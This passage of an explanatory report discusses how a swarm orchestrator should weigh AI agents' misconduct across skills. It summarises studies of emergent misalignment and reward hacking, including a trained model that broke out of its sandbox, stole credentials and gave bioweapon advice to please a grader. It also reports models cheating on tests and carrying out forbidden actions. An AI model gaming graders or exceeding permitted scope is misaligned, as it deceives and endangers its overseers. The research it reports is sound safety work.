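A plain entry fee is simpler but burdens poor participants more than wealthy ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a unit of money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. A fee large enough to cancel a wealthy player's gain of 1 from cheating is therefore a loss of at least 100 to a poor player, who can expect to gain only about 10 from taking part and so stays away. Traupman similarly doubts that a fee could prevent fake transactions without driving away legitimate users. A stake burdens honest agents less because they get it back.

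Friedman and Resnick propose a certificate that each person can obtain only once per community. A trusted issuer checks who the person is, then signs the certificate using a blind signature, a cryptographic method that prevents the issuer from learning which name the certificate belongs to. People could still take part without one, but others would have no reason to trust them. Newcomers with a certificate would owe no dues, since they could not be old members using new names. In a swarm, the certificate would have to belong to the owner, because an owner can copy an agent at will. It would also have to be hard to sell, or a fraudster could buy certificates from people who have no other use for them.

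## Whether misconduct in one skill should count in all

Gates and priors limit how much a good record in one skill helps an agent get tasks in another. The orchestrator also needs a rule for bad records. Suppose C reports a payment as done, but a check shows that C never made it and forged the receipt. The orchestrator should clearly trust C less with payments. Whether it should also trust C less with coding depends on what the forgery reveals about C.

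### Able and willing

Relying on an agent takes two beliefs, that it can do the task and that it will. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems), analysed trust as a set of beliefs and goals in the mind of the agent that trusts. They developed the analysis in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), where the degree of trust is a product:

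$$\text{trust} = \text{opportunity}\times\text{ability}\times\text{willingness}.$$

Each factor measures how strongly the trusting agent holds a belief. Opportunity covers outside conditions, such as whether the payment app is working. Willingness is itself a product of two beliefs, that the other agent intends to do the task and that it won't change its mind.

Castelfranchi and Falcone object to treating trust as a single probability because it hides whether an agent lacks ability or willingness. Their formula multiplies ability, willingness and opportunity. If opportunity is 1, an agent with an ability of 0.6 and a willingness of 0.9 gets 0.54, as does an agent with those numbers reversed. The first agent needs training or easier tasks, while the second needs a reason to behave. The formula assumes that the factors are independent, which is doubtful here, since an agent has more reason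 to fake a task that it can't do.

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) attributed trust between people at work to the trusted person's ability, integrity and benevolence, which can vary independently. Ability is specific to a domain, so a company may trust a technical expert to analyse data but not to approach an important customer. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence means wanting to do that person good, apart from any profit motive.

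So an orchestrator should probably give each agent a separate ability score for each skill, but only one honesty score. If $h_i$ is agent $i$'s honesty score and $a_{i,k}$ is its ability score in skill $k$, the estimated chance of a proper result in that skill is $h_i \times a_{i,k}$. A failed payment lowers only C's ability score in payments, but a forged receipt lowers C's honesty score and therefore its estimate in every skill.

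Mayer and colleagues describe a manager who treats others badly but is consistently good to one employee, and they leave open whether that employee should trust the manager. An AI agent could similarly serve its owner faithfully and cheat strangers.

The opposing view is that conduct depends on the situation as much as on the agent. Kerr and Cohen's sellers were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* (2025) tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in four scenarios and found that small changes in the prompt greatly affected how often they appeared to cheat. OpenAI describes models that infer what their grader rewards and adjust their behaviour to match. Tools matter too, because C can forge a receipt only if it can write to where receipts are kept.

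The dispute doesn't affect C's score for payments, because the forged payment counts there as a failure whatever caused it. A separate honesty score helps predict what C will do in other skills and judge how much damage it might do on purpose.

### How much one flag should count

Suppose 95% of agents are honest. A checker that looks for faked work wrongly flags honest agents in 0.1% of tasks and catches dishonest agents faking in 10%. The odds of honesty start at 95 to 5, or 19. A dishonest agent is 100 times as likely to be flagged on a task as an honest one, so a single flag cuts the odds to 0.19, a 16% chance of honesty.

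Clean tasks count for much less. An honest agent completes a task cleanly 99.9% of the time and a dishonest agent 90% of the time, so each clean task multiplies the odds of honesty by only 1.11. Twenty of them raise the chance of honesty from 95% to about 99%. This small gain assumes that dishonest agents fake equally often in every skill. If they deliberately behave well in easy skills, both kinds of agent are equally likely to complete those tasks cleanly, and the chance of honesty stays at 95% however many they complete.

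An honest agent has no reason to cheat, so misconduct in one skill is better evidence of how an agent will behave in others than good conduct, which a dishonest agent can imitate for as long as it likes.

How much misconduct in one skill should count in others depends on whether agents that cheat in one skill also cheat in others. Suppose that some dishonest agents cheat in every skill and the rest cheat only in coding. The table shows the chance that an agent is one that cheats at payments, before and after it is flagged for cheating in coding.

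| Share of dishonest agents that cheat in every skill | Before the flag | After the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 84% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 42% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even if only half of dishonest agents cheat everywhere, one misconduct flag in coding is a strong reason for caution with payments. If none of them do, the flag is no evidence about how the agent will handle payments. A flag is probably a false alarm if it comes from an easy skill where dishonest agents take care to behave.

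### Misconduct that spreads through training

Experiments show that language models trained to misbehave in one area can also misbehave in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned models (trained them further) on coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws and gave the user no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

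Two controls help explain the result. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Insecure code apparently caused the effect only when providing it betrayed the user. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists later studies that reproduced the effect with other training data, including bad medical advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

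These experiments compare a model with itself before and after training, so they show misconduct spreading across subjects within one model. But the original test consists of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and is weak evidence of whether a model would fake a payment. The researchers also trained the models to misbehave, whereas an orchestrator that flags an agent doesn't know whether similar training caused the misconduct.

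Dubiński and colleagues found that the spread can be much narrower when the bad examples are mixed with good ones. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

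The same thing happened with code. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked for answers written as Python code, the rate rose to 25%.

The clean results on ordinary questions were worthless as evidence about fish or code, which supports an orchestrator giving little weight to good conduct in other skills. But flagged misconduct on a seafood question would also have been a poor guide to the model's conduct on ordinary questions. Developers normally train on mixtures, so misconduct this narrow may be the more realistic pattern. A feature of the request also triggered the misconduct, and such features need not match the skills that an orchestrator tracks.

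### Cheating learned from rewards

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of misconduct that grew out of cheating during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward based on the results. Models sometimes get the reward without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. As Golechha, Black and Bloom summarise the study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models that discovered ways to do this in coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated ones. Dubiński and colleagues add that, after further training on human feedback, the misconduct remained only in some contexts.

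*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a 2026 follow-up, shows more clearly where the misconduct spreads. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus in 80 training environments they knew a model could cheat. Later, in simulated security tests, the model broke out of its isolated computer, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

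The model cheated across very different skills, but it appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when no misconduct would earn a high reward. Much of the work in a swarm does offer a score to win. Xia and Wang count only tasks whose outcome a program can check, and to an agent such a program may look just like a grader. If an agent cheats on a coding test, the orchestrator has good reason to suspect it on other tasks that a program checks, and less reason elsewhere.

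Cheating can also spread from small harms to large ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 invented tasks that vary in how much harm cheating would do. Models finetuned to cheat where the harm was minor became much more likely to cheat where it was serious. Researchers deliberately caused the cheating in all these studies, so the results show that misconduct can spread within a model, but not how often it does among agents on the market.

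### Cheating rates by model

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a public tracker that measures how often models cheat in 25 scenarios. TechRadar, in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the company's argument that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about higher-stakes cases. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates at both ends of the ranking. The last column below is a new calculation that assumes every scenario counts equally.

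| Model | Cheating rate | Fewest scenarios in which it can have cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16 |

The rates show that models differ enormously in how often they cheat on average, but not whether a model that cheats in one skill is likely to cheat in another. Claude Fable 5.2 could have reached 4.1% by cheating nearly every time in one scenario and almost never in the others, or by cheating occasionally in all of them. Only the highest rates imply that a model cheated in many scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16, but those could all call for similar skills. Gray Swan could settle the question by reporting separate rates for each scenario, which would show whether the models that cheat most in one also cheat most in the rest.

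The tracker's other tests suggest that a single score for good conduct would be too coarse. OpenAI's models had the lowest cheating rates, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon was best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. These attacks succeeded against it in 2.3% of cases. An orchestrator may therefore need to record how well an agent resists attacks separately from how often it cheats.

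An average cheating rate is still a useful starting point, and agents that run on a model with a high rate should begin with a lower chance of honesty than the 95% in the example. But dividing agents into honest and dishonest is too simple. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out in cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute. If every model cheats sometimes, the orchestrator should estimate a cheating rate for each agent, and it learns much less from one flag than it would if honest agents never cheated.

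### Telling deceit from failure

A attempted ten payments and succeeded at four. An agent that could make every payment but skipped six would have the same record. Its failures should count in every skill, while A's should count only in payments, so a log of successes and failures isn't enough to decide where a failure should count.

The orchestrator needs evidence that a lack of skill doesn't explain, such as a forged receipt or an altered test. It could also set a task that nobody can complete and see which agents report success, though even a false report may be an honest mistake. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o read invented conversations between a professor and a student and judged their competence and willingness separately, as an orchestrator needs to do. When the student missed a second deadline without asking for help, GPT-4o described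 trust in the student's competence as fragile but found the student still willing to improve. But it also reported falsely that the professor had given certain advice, apparently without any motive to deceive.

An agent's written reasoning can help show whether its misconduct was deliberate. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that scored them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the benchmark's finding that in 72% of the episodes, the model gave an explicit rationale for the exploit, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving. Such reasoning shows that the model chose the shortcut, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. An outside agent may also keep its reasoning private.

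In its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute doesn't judge motives and counts an action as cheating if it goes beyond the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. An orchestrator could do the same, but some of the violations it recorded would come from agents that misunderstood the instructions.

### False accusations and new names

With the checker in the example, an honest agent that completes 1,000 tasks has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, so a rule that bars agents from every skill after one flag would eventually remove most of the busiest honest agents. The chance that an agent with one flag is honest also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. It would rise from 16% to 66% if the checker wrongly flagged honest agents in 1% of tasks instead of 0.1%.

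A mistaken bar does more harm when it covers every skill. If the orchestrator wrongly bars B from payments alone, it has to use C instead, and average regret rises from 0 to 0.07. If it bars B from every skill, it also loses B's bill-splitting, and average regret rises to 0.12.

A flagged agent can regain trust if the orchestrator keeps checking it. In the example, 45 clean tasks bring the chance that it is honest back to 95%, if those tasks are in skills where a dishonest agent would have faked at the usual rate. Easy tasks that the agent chose itself shouldn't count.

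The orchestrator can also base its response on what is at stake. If dishonest agents cheat in every skill, the chance that the checker will catch the agent faking its next task rises from 0.5% to 8.4% after one flag. For a payment where faking would cost $8, the expected loss rises from $0.04 to $0.67, still too little to justify a $2 check. For one where faking would cost $500, the expected loss rises from $2.50 to $42.

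Accusations from other agents may be slander. A rival that wants B's payment work could falsely accuse B of fraud, and a penalty that applied to every skill would let the rival take B's other work too. Suppose rivals falsely accuse every agent, honest or not, in 5% of its tasks. One accusation should then lower the chance that B is honest from 95% to only 87%, but an orchestrator that ignored the possibility of slander would lower it to 16%.

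In Xia and Wang's setting, a rival can't invent a failure because a program verifies each outcome. They note that an agent passing on records could still withhold some, so a rival might report B's one flag and leave out B's clean tasks. An accusation of deceit also needs its own evidence, which the orchestrator should examine before letting the accusation count in other skills.

An agent with a bad record can also drop its identity and return as a newcomer, and it has more reason to do so if misconduct in one skill is penalized in all. Suppose that for every 100 genuine newcomers, of whom 95% are honest, 20 flagged agents return under new names, of whom only 16% are honest. The chance that an apparent newcomer is honest then falls from 95% to 82%. Attaching misconduct to the agent's owner would prevent this where the orchestrator can verify who the owner is.
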